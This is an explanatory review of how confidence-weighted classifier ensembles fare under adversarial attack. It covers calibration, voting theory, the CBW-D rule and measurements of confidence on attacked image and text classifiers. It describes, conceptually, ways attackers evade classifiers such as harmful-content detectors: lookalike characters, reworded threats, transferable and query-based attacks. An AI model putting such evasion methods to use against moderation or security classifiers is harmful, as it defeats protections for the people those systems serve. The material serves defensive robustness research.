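# Confidence weighting and reliability weighting in classifier ensembles under adversarial attack

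## Ensembles, confidence and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a social media post, to one of a fixed list of classes. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into a single decision. Engineers build ensembles because different classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so several members that are right can outweigh one that is wrong. Most classifiers also attach a probability to their answer, and many ensembles give more weight to members with higher probabilities. This is sensible as long as answers with higher probabilities are more often correct. An attacker who can alter the input may be able to make a member assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and the ensemble can then give that member more weight than the others.

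### From scores to probabilities

A neural network classifier first computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a network gives a photograph scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The confidence of the prediction is the largest probability, 66.5%, and cat's margin over dog is 42 percentage points.

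Tripling every score, to 6, 3 and 0, keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 95%. Softmax only makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to one. It doesn't check either confidence figure against reality, so it will divide 100% between cat, dog and fox even if the photograph shows a teapot.

A classifier's stated confidence therefore has to be checked against its accuracy, and the classifier is calibrated if the two match. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The paper measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. ResNet-110, a 110-layer network,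 had a calibration error of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because its confidence was well above its accuracy. One likely reason for this overconfidence is that once a network gets nearly all its training images right, training can still reduce its loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%.

An easy repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number that the engineer fits on held-out data. This is the reverse of the tripling above, and it cut ResNet-110's calibration error to 1.26%. The order of the classes never changes, so the predictions don't either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the method changes only the model's average confidence, not its accuracy.

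The overconfidence was found in the networks of 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident instead. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly but was underconfident, with a calibration error of 9.4%. Temperature scaling reduced that error to 1.6%. On badly corrupted photographs, though, temperature scaling could make calibration worse. At the most severe level of corruption, it increased the calibration error of EVA, another recent model, by 3.4 percentage points.

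Calibration is also a property of a collection of predictions. If a calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and their confidence scores will be the same as those of the correct predictions. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) searched for such errors after calibrating every classifier with temperature scaling, so that poor calibration could not explain the results. An attacker can create new inputs instead of searching for existing errors, and good calibration on the original inputs does not imply good calibration on the new ones.

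The Brier score grades a single prediction by the squared distance between the predicted probability p and the outcome y. In detecting harmful posts, for example, p is the predicted probability of harm, and y is 1 if the post is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A detector that puts the chance of harm at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the post is harmful and 0.81 if it is harmless, while a prediction of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower is better, so the score penalises confident errors heavily. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define which predictions should carry more weight in an ensemble. But y is unknown when a post arrives, so an ensemble can only estimate which of its predictions are better.

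### Ways to combine the members

Suppose that three members put the probability that a post is harmful at 60%, 60% and 5%, and that the ensemble flags anything above 50%. The common rules disagree about this post:

- Majority vote: each member names a class and the class with the most votes wins. The ensemble flags the post, two to one.
- Plain average: the ensemble takes the mean of the probabilities, which is 42%, and lets the post through.
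- Fixed weights: the engineer gives each member a weight before deployment, perhaps from its record on test data. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 the average is 54.5%, and the ensemble flags the post.
- Weights that change with the input: the ensemble computes fresh weights for every post. If it makes them proportional to confidence (60%, 60% and 95%, since the third member is 95% sure that the post is harmless), the average falls to 36%.
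- Selection: the ensemble picks one member and ignores the rest. If it picks the most confident, the post goes through.

These numbers don't show which answer is right. The third member may have detected a joke that the other two missed, in which case its influence is justified. Or someone may have reworded the post to fool that member in particular.

Confidence weighting is any rule that gives a prediction more influence when its own confidence or margin is higher. A plain average already does this mildly, because a member that outputs 5% pulls the mean further from 50% than one that outputs 60%. Rules usually called confidence weighting also add an explicit weight. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) compared several of these in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. One multiplies each member's probabilities by its confidence score. Another, "confidence voting",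 gives the most confident of n members n/2 votes, so in an ensemble of five its prediction wins if at least one other member agrees. A third, "dictator voting", uses only the most confident member's prediction.

Chai and colleagues point out that methods with changing weights usually assume that a higher probability means a more accurate prediction. This assumption is often fair for ordinary inputs, but they reject it for adversarial ones.

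### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, without changing its true class, to make a classifier get it wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a slight alteration as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original, x′ is the altered version, D measures the distance between them and ε is a small limit. For images, a common choice is to let no pixel change by more than ε. Distance is a poorer guide for other kinds of input, because an altered malicious program must still do its damage and an altered threat must still read as a threat. Chai and colleagues give examples of text altered at the character level (a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin lookalike), the word level (a milder insult in place of a cruder one) and the sentence level (a death threat that becomes a wish to send someone to heaven).

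The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern that shifted each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

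Their explanation is that the effects of such tiny changes add up across many pixels. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the classifier's loss, and moves the pixel by ε in that direction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, with weights that average 0.01 in size. Shifting every value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the score raises it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. If this is the score of a wrong class and the other scores don't change, the softmax odds of that class against each of the others rise by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. On this account, the same shifts that move an input into the wrong class can also move it far past the decision boundary, so that the classifier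 is confident in its error.

### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data, and can directly compute which changes to an input will cause errors. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which are either confidence scores or just the final labels. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Hiding the confidence scores makes black-box attacks harder but not impossible. According to NIST, recent techniques can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

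An attacker with little or no access to the target can also train a substitute classifier, use full knowledge of it to make adversarial inputs, and submit those to the real system. This relies on transfer, which is when an adversarial input made for one classifier also fools another. Transfer matters a great deal for ensembles because one input may fool most of the members if they share weaknesses. That would weaken the usual argument for an ensemble, which is that fooling most of the members should be much harder than fooling one. Chai and colleagues cite an attack on a text classifier that succeeded every time against its original target and fooled two classifiers of different design 84.9% and 90.2% of the time.

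Averaging also offered limited protection in an early experiment. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used an evolutionary search to produce images that mean nothing to a person but that a classifier labels with high confidence. Unlike adversarial inputs, these images have no true class to preserve. When the search targeted the plain average of three networks with different architectures, it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of 1,000 classes.

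Real attackers may not need any of this machinery. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, itself an ensemble, which passed the cases it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, and their makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. (A sample of uncertain cases cannot, of course, contain the pages that fooled the detector with high confidence.)

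Attacks also differ in how the attacker uses what they know. A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence under test, whereas an adaptive attack takes full account of it. An attacker who knows every parameter of every member is still making a fixed attack if they run a standard attack on one member and ignore how the ensemble sets its weights. Carlini and colleagues consider such evaluations to be "of very limited utility". Existing attacks were developed against existing defences, and they can fail on a new one for incidental reasons. For instance, the defence may garble the gradients that the attack follows, while the adversarial inputs still exist for a better attack to find. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows the method. The defender can keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace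 and nobody can extract it through queries, but the weighting rule is not that kind of secret.

### Measuring the damage

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the system misclassifies. The denominator for accuracy after attack also includes the inputs that the system got wrong before the attack. If a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 posts correctly, and an attacker alters those 900 and causes the detector to misclassify 360 of them, the attack success rate is 40% and the accuracy after attack is 54%. In one of the larger drops that Chai and colleagues collect, swapping in lookalike and invisible characters reduced a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

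Both figures depend on the attack. Defenders want to know the success rate of the best possible attack, but Carlini and colleagues explain that this is usually intractable to compute, so researchers approximate it with the attacks they have. A low success rate might therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that attacks have often been tested poorly, and introduces a standard benchmark, AttackBench, to identify the implementations that come closest to the best possible attack. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research into language models, judges that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of small perturbations, partly because of loose evaluation.

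The most established defence for a single classifier is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial inputs labelled with their true class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model with equal weight on ordinary and adversarial images of handwritten digits, generating new adversarial images as the model changed. Its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it was still confident in its remaining errors. NIST lists the method among the most promising defences but warns that it tends to reduce accuracy, and Chai and colleagues add that it mostly protects against the kinds of attack used in training. Adversarially trained members of an ensemble will therefore still be wrong sometimes, so the ensemble still needs a rule for weighting them.

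Confidence is the obvious basis for weighting an ensemble's predictions because every member already outputs it, but an attacker can manipulate it. The alternative is to weight by reliability, the probability that a prediction is correct on the given input, whatever its stated confidence. Reliability weighting covers any rule that estimates this probability from something other than the prediction's own confidence, such as agreement among members or the input's similarity to training examples of the predicted class. These estimates can also be wrong, and an attacker who knows about them can try to manipulate them.

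## Theory: when confidence deserves weight and how one fooled member takes over

Voting theory supports weighting predictions by confidence. Long before anyone attacked a neural network, researchers had derived a formula for how much influence each member of a group should have, and calibrated confidence is the input it requires. The formula can also be used to calculate how far wrong an ensemble goes when an attacker controls the confidence.

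### The best weights for independent voters

Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and neither is more likely in advance. Each voter has a known probability p of picking the correct option, and voters make mistakes independently. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found that the best rule is a weighted vote in which each voter has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same theorem. This weight is the voter's log-odds of being right. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for a voter who is right half the time, 2.2 for one who is right 90% of the time, and −2.2 for one who is right 10% of the time. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because, with only two options, their vote is evidence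 for the other one.

The logarithm appears because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* with three students judging a criminal case. One student thinks the suspect is innocent and has a 76% chance of being right, so on that vote alone the odds of innocence are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. The other two think the suspect is guilty but have only a 51% chance of being right, so each of their votes divides the odds by 1.04. That leaves odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the suspect is innocent, whereas a simple majority vote would have found the suspect guilty.

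*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof that no other rule does better. For any set of votes, either the voters who chose the first option are right and the rest are wrong, or the reverse. The weighted sum of the votes is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of these two cases, so its sign always indicates the more likely case.

Shapley and Grofman work through a group of five whose members are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two voters alone. Log-odds weights (2.20 for each strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one) raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't. In another group, with reliabilities of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best voter's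 weight is greater than the other two combined, so the best rule is to let that voter decide alone. Under this theory, one member can therefore be right to overrule all the others, provided that it really is so much more reliable.

### From a voter's record to a single prediction

In this theorem, p is fixed for each voter, but a classifier is more reliable on some inputs than on others, and its confidence may indicate which. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to this case. If every member is perfectly calibrated and their responses are independent given the true class, the best weight for each prediction is the log-odds of its confidence.

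The benefit can be large. If three members are each right 70% of the time and always state a confidence of 70%, their confidence doesn't separate good predictions from bad ones, and the group is right 78.4% of the time. If each member is instead certain and right on 40% of inputs, and guesses with a stated confidence of 50% on the rest, it is still right 70% of the time. But the group can then be wrong only when all three members are guessing, which happens 21.6% of the time, and even then it is right half the time, so the group's accuracy is 89.2%. Meyen and colleagues prove that these are the lowest and highest group accuracies possible for three members that are each right 70% of the time.

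These results require calibration and cover only two classes. Meyen and colleagues (2025) also warn that a simple majority may do better than a weighted vote if confidence is biased badly enough.

Plain averaging already favours confident members mildly. With two classes, a member's pull on the average is proportional to p − ½, where p is its confidence. Berend and Kontorovich use the same expression to weight voters whose reliability they can only estimate from a few past decisions, because the log-odds formula would give infinite weight to a voter with three correct answers out of three. They note that when p is near ½, p − ½ is essentially a first-order approximation to the log-odds, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the vote. So plain averaging is close to the best rule for members that are calibrated, independent and not very sure.

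The two rules diverge for confident members. Going from 60% to 99% confidence multiplies a member's influence on a plain average by about 5, but multiplies its log-odds by about 11. From 99% to 99.99%, its influence on the average hardly changes, while its log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2. Berend and Kontorovich consider the simpler weight's inability to exploit a single highly competent voter, as the optimal rule does, a drawback. Under attack, it is also a safeguard, because it limits the influence of a single fooled member.

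### What an attack does to the weight

The best weight depends on the probability that a prediction is right, but the ensemble has access only to the member's confidence. The two match on average for a calibrated member on ordinary inputs, but an attack can make them differ.

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey et al., 2019) describes the attacker's goal as maximising the classifier's loss on the true class. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so raising the loss lowers that probability. With two classes, the wrong class's probability rises by the same amount, and once it passes 50% it is the member's confidence.

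An attacker who maximises a member's loss also maximises its weight, even without knowing the weighting rule. If the loss is L, the true class has a probability of e^(−L), so the member's weight, which is the log-odds of its wrong prediction, is log(e^L − 1). This is almost equal to L once L is above about 3. For example, a loss of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence in the wrong class and a weight of 4.6.

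Not every attack makes the member so confident. An attacker who only needs to change the label could stop as soon as it changes, leaving the fooled member barely above 50% confidence. With more than two classes, the probability might spread out, leaving the true class with 1% and three wrong classes with 33% each. But Dubey and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes a series of small steps to increase the loss, and its update rule has no condition for stopping when the label changes.

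Suppose that an attacked member predicts the wrong class with a confidence of 0.99, and that such predictions are right only 5% of the time. Weighting by confidence gives the prediction a weight of log(0.99/0.01) = +4.6, but weighting by reliability gives it log(0.05/0.95) = −2.9. The correct weight is negative because the prediction is evidence for the other class. Using the confidence weight instead multiplies the ensemble's odds in favor of the wrong class by 99 × 19 = 1,881.

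The ensemble has no information about which inputs are adversarial, so the right weight also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs and 5% of the time on adversarial ones. If one in a hundred of these predictions comes from an adversarial input, their overall reliability is 98.1%, and the right weight is 3.9. If one in ten does, the reliability is 89.6% and the weight falls to 2.2. When adversarial inputs account for slightly more than half, the weight should be zero. The member's confidence is 99% in every case, so it can't be used to estimate this share.

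### The CBW-D rule

Dubey and colleagues introduced CBW-D (confidence-based weighting and diversity), a well-known confidence-weighting rule, as part of a defence against adversarial images. The system searches a database of web photographs for the 50 most similar to the suspicious image, classifies those instead of the image itself, and takes a weighted average of their class probabilities. Some of the retrieved photographs don't belong to any of the classes. Predictions for these tend to have very low confidence, so giving less weight to low-confidence predictions filters them out.

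This worked better than equal weights. With a database of a billion photographs, CBW-D raised accuracy from 65.9% to 68.1% on ordinary images, and from 41.5% to 46.2% on adversarial images made with the same network but without knowledge of the defence. However, the rule was weighting predictions on photographs that the attacker had not altered. The attacker could only affect which photographs the search retrieved, so a confident prediction on one of them was still reasonable evidence of what it showed. (Dubey and colleagues also designed attacks on the search itself, and these broke the defence when the attacker had full knowledge of it.)

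Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, applied the rule to text. A language classifier represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method makes several copies of a sentence, 16 in the main tests, and replaces each word's embedding in every copy with a random mixture of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. The same classifier then predicts a class for each copy, so the ensemble's members are copies of one input rather than different classifiers. The weight of each prediction is

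w = Σ (p_top − p_j)^r

where p_top is the probability of the predicted class, j runs over all the other classes, and r is an exponent that Zhou and colleagues chose by cross-validation. The original version by Dubey and colleagues counts only the 20 classes that rank next after the top one, and uses an exponent of 3.

A news classifier with four classes might give an article probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The gaps are 0.50, 0.64 and 0.66, so with r = 1 the weight is 1.80. For a less certain prediction of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the gaps are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and the weight is 0.60. The first prediction has three times the influence of the second. With r = 3, the weights are 0.675 and 0.036, and the ratio rises to almost 19. The weighted average multiplies each set of probabilities by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight.

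Zhou and colleagues justify the rule by saying that more confident predictions should have more weight. But each of their copies comes from a sentence that an attacker may already have altered, so the attack can affect the confidence of all the predictions. Their experiments also don't isolate the effect of the weights. Using a single copy instead of the ensemble reduced accuracy on film reviews by 9.4 percentage points under the strongest attack, but some or all of that loss could come from no longer averaging predictions.

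### One fooled member against two

A small example shows how the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Its numbers, and the general condition derived from it below, are original arithmetic, not published results. An ensemble of three members chooses between two classes. Two members give the true class a probability of 0.75. An attacker has fooled the third, which gives the wrong class 0.99.

| Rule | Ensemble's probability for the wrong class | Decision |
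|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | none (two votes to one) | Right |
| Plain average | 0.497 | Right |
| CBW-D with r = 1 | 0.616 | Wrong |
| CBW-D with r = 3 | 0.835 | Wrong |
| Log-odds of stated confidence | 0.917 | Wrong |
| Most confident member decides | 0.990 | Wrong |

The plain average for the wrong class is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.99)/3, just under a half. With two classes, CBW-D uses only one gap, so when r = 1 each member's weight is its margin: 0.50 for each correct member and 0.98 for the fooled one. The weighted average is (0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.99)/1.98 = 0.616.

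The log-odds rule, which is optimal when it has the right inputs, does worse here than either version of CBW-D. The two correct votes give odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 for the true class, and the fooled vote gives odds of 99 to 1 against it, so the combined odds are 11 to 1 for the wrong class. If the formula were given the members' actual reliabilities of 75%, 75% and 5%, it would assign the wrong class a probability of 0.6%.

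The pattern is also the same as in the case of the three students, where one confident vote rightly overruled two hesitant ones, so the confidence figures alone don't distinguish the two cases.

### How many correct members it takes

With two classes, the example generalises easily. Let K members be correct, each with a margin of m, and let one fooled member have a margin of c. CBW-D gives each member a weight equal to its margin raised to the power r. A member's pull on the average is its weight times its margin, so the correct members pull with a combined force of K × m^(r+1), and the fooled member pulls the other way with c^(r+1). The ensemble is right only if the first is larger, which means that

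m > c / K^(1/(r+1))

Plain averaging is the case r = 0, where the condition is m > c/K. In the example above, the average was only just correct because the correct members had margins of 0.50 and needed more than 0.49. As r grows, the divisor shrinks from K towards 1 and the condition approaches m > c, so in the limit the most confident member decides however many others disagree. An exponent of −1 cancels out the margins and gives a simple majority vote.

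Suppose one member of a three-member ensemble is fooled at 99% confidence. For the ensemble to classify the input correctly, the two correct members each need a confidence above 74.5% under plain averaging, 84.6% with r = 1 and 91.2% with r = 3. The next table gives the number of correct members needed if each has a confidence of 75%.

| Rule | Fooled member at 99% | Fooled member at almost 100% |
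|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 |
| Plain average | 2 | 2 |
| CBW-D with r = 1 | 4 | 4 |
| CBW-D with r = 3 | 15 | 16 |
| Log-odds of stated confidence | 5 | No upper limit |
| Most confident member decides | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Plain averaging and CBW-D limit the damage a fooled member can do, because a margin can't exceed 1. Log-odds have no upper limit, so it takes nine correct members to outvote a fooled member with 99.99% confidence, and thirteen to outvote one with 99.9999%. At exactly 100% the weight is undefined, and the 2021 paper by Meyen and colleagues adopts the convention that the group then becomes certain too. That convention is sensible for people who are only certain when they have good reason to be, but it would let one fooled classifier with 100% confidence decide for the whole ensemble.

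A rule can also limit the influence of confidence directly. The "confidence voting" that Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested gives the most confident of n members n/2 votes. In the three-member example, the fooled member therefore gets 1.5 votes and loses to the other two members, who have 2 votes together.

The condition also shows a danger in choosing r by cross-validation. If the validation data contain only ordinary inputs, a high r may look attractive because it gives less weight to low-confidence predictions, which are more often wrong. But validation on these data would not measure how many more correct members the ensemble then needs to outvote a fooled one.

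### Many classes, correlated errors and several fooled members

With more than two classes, the outcome also depends on where the correct members put their remaining probability, which the condition leaves out. Suppose there are ten classes and the same three members, and each member spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. The plain average now favours the true class, by 0.50 to 0.35. CBW-D with r = 1 also favours the true class, by 0.45 to 0.42, but with r = 3 it favours the wrong class, by 0.57 to 0.33. If the correct members instead put all of their remaining 25% on the class that the attacker is promoting, even r = 1 favours the wrong class, by 0.55 to 0.45. More classes can therefore help the correct members, but they may not help much if the attacker picks a wrong class to which those members already give substantial probability.

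Independence is a more serious problem. Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule, since it's easy to estimate whether one option is more common than the other. Meyen and colleagues (2021) give the example of radiologists who all study the same X-ray. A poor image affects all of their opinions, and in the worst case several opinions contain no more information than one. Ensemble members likewise all receive the same altered input. If three members are each right 90% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the log-odds rule multiplies their odds to get 729 to 1, when the true odds are still 9 to 1.

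Shapley and Grofman analyse a case that resembles an ensemble with one fooled member. One of three voters is always wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right, say, 90% of the time. A majority vote is then right 81% of the time. But a unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the voter who is always wrong. A rule that follows any two-to-one majority and rejects any unanimous vote is right 82% of the time, and no set of weights can reproduce it. For less extreme correlations, they suggest sorting the voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting the blocs by log-odds as if each were a single voter. In an ensemble, members that tend to be fooled by the same attacks would form a natural bloc.

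When an attack transfers, it may fool several members at once. If it fools J members, each with a margin of c, the condition becomes m > c × (J/K)^(1/(r+1)). When J equals K, the correct members must be more confident than the fooled ones. Confidence weighting can then help. For example, if an attack pushes three of five members just over the boundary, they might choose the wrong class with 60% confidence while the other two still give the true class 95%. A majority vote would choose the wrong class. A plain average would give the wrong class only 38% and so choose the true one, and CBW-D would do so by a wider margin. Whether confidence weighting helps or harms therefore depends on how many members are fooled and how confident they are compared with the others.

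## Measurements of confidence on ordinary and adversarial inputs

A weighting rule compares several classifiers on the same input, but most measurements of confidence cover one classifier and many inputs. As a result, it is easy to confuse three claims:

- Wrong predictions can be confident. A single example proves this, such as the panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.
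- Wrong predictions are, on average, as confident as right ones.
- When members disagree about an input, the wrong ones are more confident than the right ones.

Confidence weighting fails if wrong members are more confident than right ones on the inputs where they disagree. (If every member predicts the same class, no set of weights can change the decision.) Average confidence doesn't settle this, as a made-up example shows. Two ensembles have two members each, and each ensemble classifies two inputs:

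| | Input on which the members disagree | Input on which both are right | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | Right member 90%, wrong member 80% | 75% each | 80% | 80% |
| Ensemble B | Right member 60%, wrong member 70% | 99% each | 86% | 70% |

On average, confidence looks useless in ensemble A and informative in ensemble B. But on the only input where weights matter, it favours the right member in A and the wrong member in B.

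### Ordinary inputs

On ordinary inputs, confident predictions are usually right. Inoue (2019), in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, sorted 50,000 ImageNet photographs by a GoogLeNet network's confidence in its predictions. The network got 43 of the 5,000 most confident predictions wrong (0.9%), and 139 of the next 5,000 (2.8%).

Averaging improved accuracy only on photographs with low confidence. Even in the sixth tenth, where the first network was wrong 29.6% of the time, the second network didn't help. The two networks tended to make the same confident mistakes, including all 43 in the top tenth and 136 of the 139 in the next. They disagreed on only two photographs in the top tenth, and the first network must have been right on both because they shared every error there. This is weak evidence in favour of confidence, since there are only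 two cases and Inoue doesn't give the second network's confidence for them.

The pattern was similar for AlexNet, an older network. When AlexNet made the first prediction and the much more accurate GoogLeNet made the second, averaging the two still brought no significant gain on the fifth of the photographs predicted with the most confidence.

Inoue explains this by distinguishing two kinds of error. Near a boundary that a network has learned properly, its confidence is low and small random differences decide the class, so averaging helps. But a network can also miss a whole region, such as a small pocket of unusual cats surrounded by dogs. It then misclassifies everything there with high confidence, and a second network of the same design tends to miss the same region. No weighting rule can correct an error when no member predicts the right class.

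An attacker can create a case that was rare in Inoue's data, in which one member is confidently wrong and the others are right. This is another reason not to choose a weighting rule based on ordinary inputs alone. Inoue used his finding to save computation by running no further networks once the prediction is confident enough. His system accepts a first prediction as final if its confidence is at least 99.99%. This is sensible for ordinary photographs, but under attack it would let a single fooled network determine the result.

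More recent networks also tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, 0.5 means it gives no information about which predictions are correct, and anything lower means wrong predictions tend to have higher confidence. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found average values of 0.876 for convolutional networks and 0.891 for vision transformers, a newer design, across four image collections. Fourteen networks trained specifically on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 0.920.

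### Confidence as a weight on ordinary inputs

A score that predicts errors well can still make a poor weight. Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested three scores both as predictors of errors and as weights. Two come from the softmax output. They are the largest probability and the entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. The third is their own distance score. A late layer of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the new image's list is compared with those of its nearest training images. A neighbour at distance d contributes e^(−d) to a total, and the score is the share of that total from neighbours of the predicted class. For example, if two neighbours of the predicted class are at distance 1 and one neighbour of another class is at distance 2, the score is (0.368 + 0.368)/(0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135) = 0.845.

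How well the distance score predicted errors depended on how the network was trained. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.828 for the largest probability and 0.833 for entropy. Training that also pulled images of the same class closer together raised it to 0.853 and hardly changed the other two. On STL-10, another set of photographs, adversarial training raised it to 0.863, compared with 0.816 for entropy.

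Mandelbaum and Weinshall then used the scores to combine ensembles of different sizes and compositions, repeating each experiment at least five times with new networks. Every weighting or voting rule they tried that did not use the distance score did worse than a plain average of the softmax outputs. An average weighted by the distance score did best. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring whether confidence ranks members correctly on the same input, because it compares the resulting decisions, but it covers only ordinary inputs.

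Confidence can predict errors fairly well and still make a poor weight. One possible reason is that a plain average already favours confident members, so an explicit weight counts confidence a second time. The log-odds theorem supports a steeper rule than the average, but only for calibrated members that err independently, and Inoue's networks were far from independent. The AUROC also partly measures how well confidence separates easy images from hard ones, which does not help a weighting rule because all the members classify the same image.

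In *Confidence ensembles*, Zoppi and Popov (2025) report better results for two designs that use confidence, although weighting predictions by confidence contributed little. They used 13 types of classifier and 23 tabular datasets, mostly records of network traffic, hard drives and industrial equipment. ConfBag trains each member on a random part of the table and ignores any prediction below a confidence threshold. ConfBoost trains its members in sequence, giving each new member more of the training rows on which the previous one was unsure, whether or not the previous prediction was right. Both designs can average the predictions equally or weight them by confidence.

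Zoppi and Popov measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. A single decision tree scored 0.747. With 20 trees, ordinary bagging (training each tree on a random part of the data) scored 0.791 and ConfBag 0.804, while ordinary boosting (concentrating on earlier mistakes) scored 0.769 and ConfBoost 0.803. Some of the advantage of ConfBag and ConfBoost over single classifiers may come from tuning, because in the main comparison Zoppi and Popov tried 162 settings of ConfBag and 54 of ConfBoost for each type of classifier and kept the best score on each dataset, but ran the single classifiers with default settings.

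The weights made only a slight difference to ConfBag and no major difference to ConfBoost, and the same was true for unfamiliar inputs. Zoppi and Popov removed some types of attack or fault from the training data and counted how many of them the systems caught. A decision tree alone caught 42.6%. ConfBoost caught 66.7% without confidence weights and 66.1% with them. When their figures are averaged over all 13 types of classifier, the weights added about 0.4 percentage points for ConfBag and 0.5 for ConfBoost. So most of the benefit came from how the ensemble members learned. Some of these inputs were records of cyberattacks, but nobody had altered them to fool the classifiers.

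### Image classifiers under attack

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of confidence under attack. It compares 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with models of the same architecture that had only ordinary training. For each model, it measures the average confidence of correct predictions and of wrong ones, on clean images and under two attacks. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses full knowledge of the model. The other, Squares, has no access to the model's internals and changes the image at random until the predicted label changes.

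The ordinary models were highly confident in all their predictions, right or wrong, even on clean images. Under PGD, their wrong predictions were on average more confident than their right ones, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained models were less confident in general and made fewer mistakes under PGD, and their confidence still separated right predictions from wrong ones.

Adversarial training did not help in every case. Confidence separated right from wrong predictions about equally well in robust and ordinary models, both on clean images and under Squares. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the robust models have overfitted to the kind of attack used in their training. Part of the explanation may also be that Squares stops as soon as the label flips, which should leave even an ordinary model with little confidence in the wrong class.

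Low confidence can also be uninformative. Two unusual designs, one of them an ensemble of three networks, had much lower confidence than the rest, with or without adversarial training. But their confidence was about as low on correct predictions as on wrong ones.

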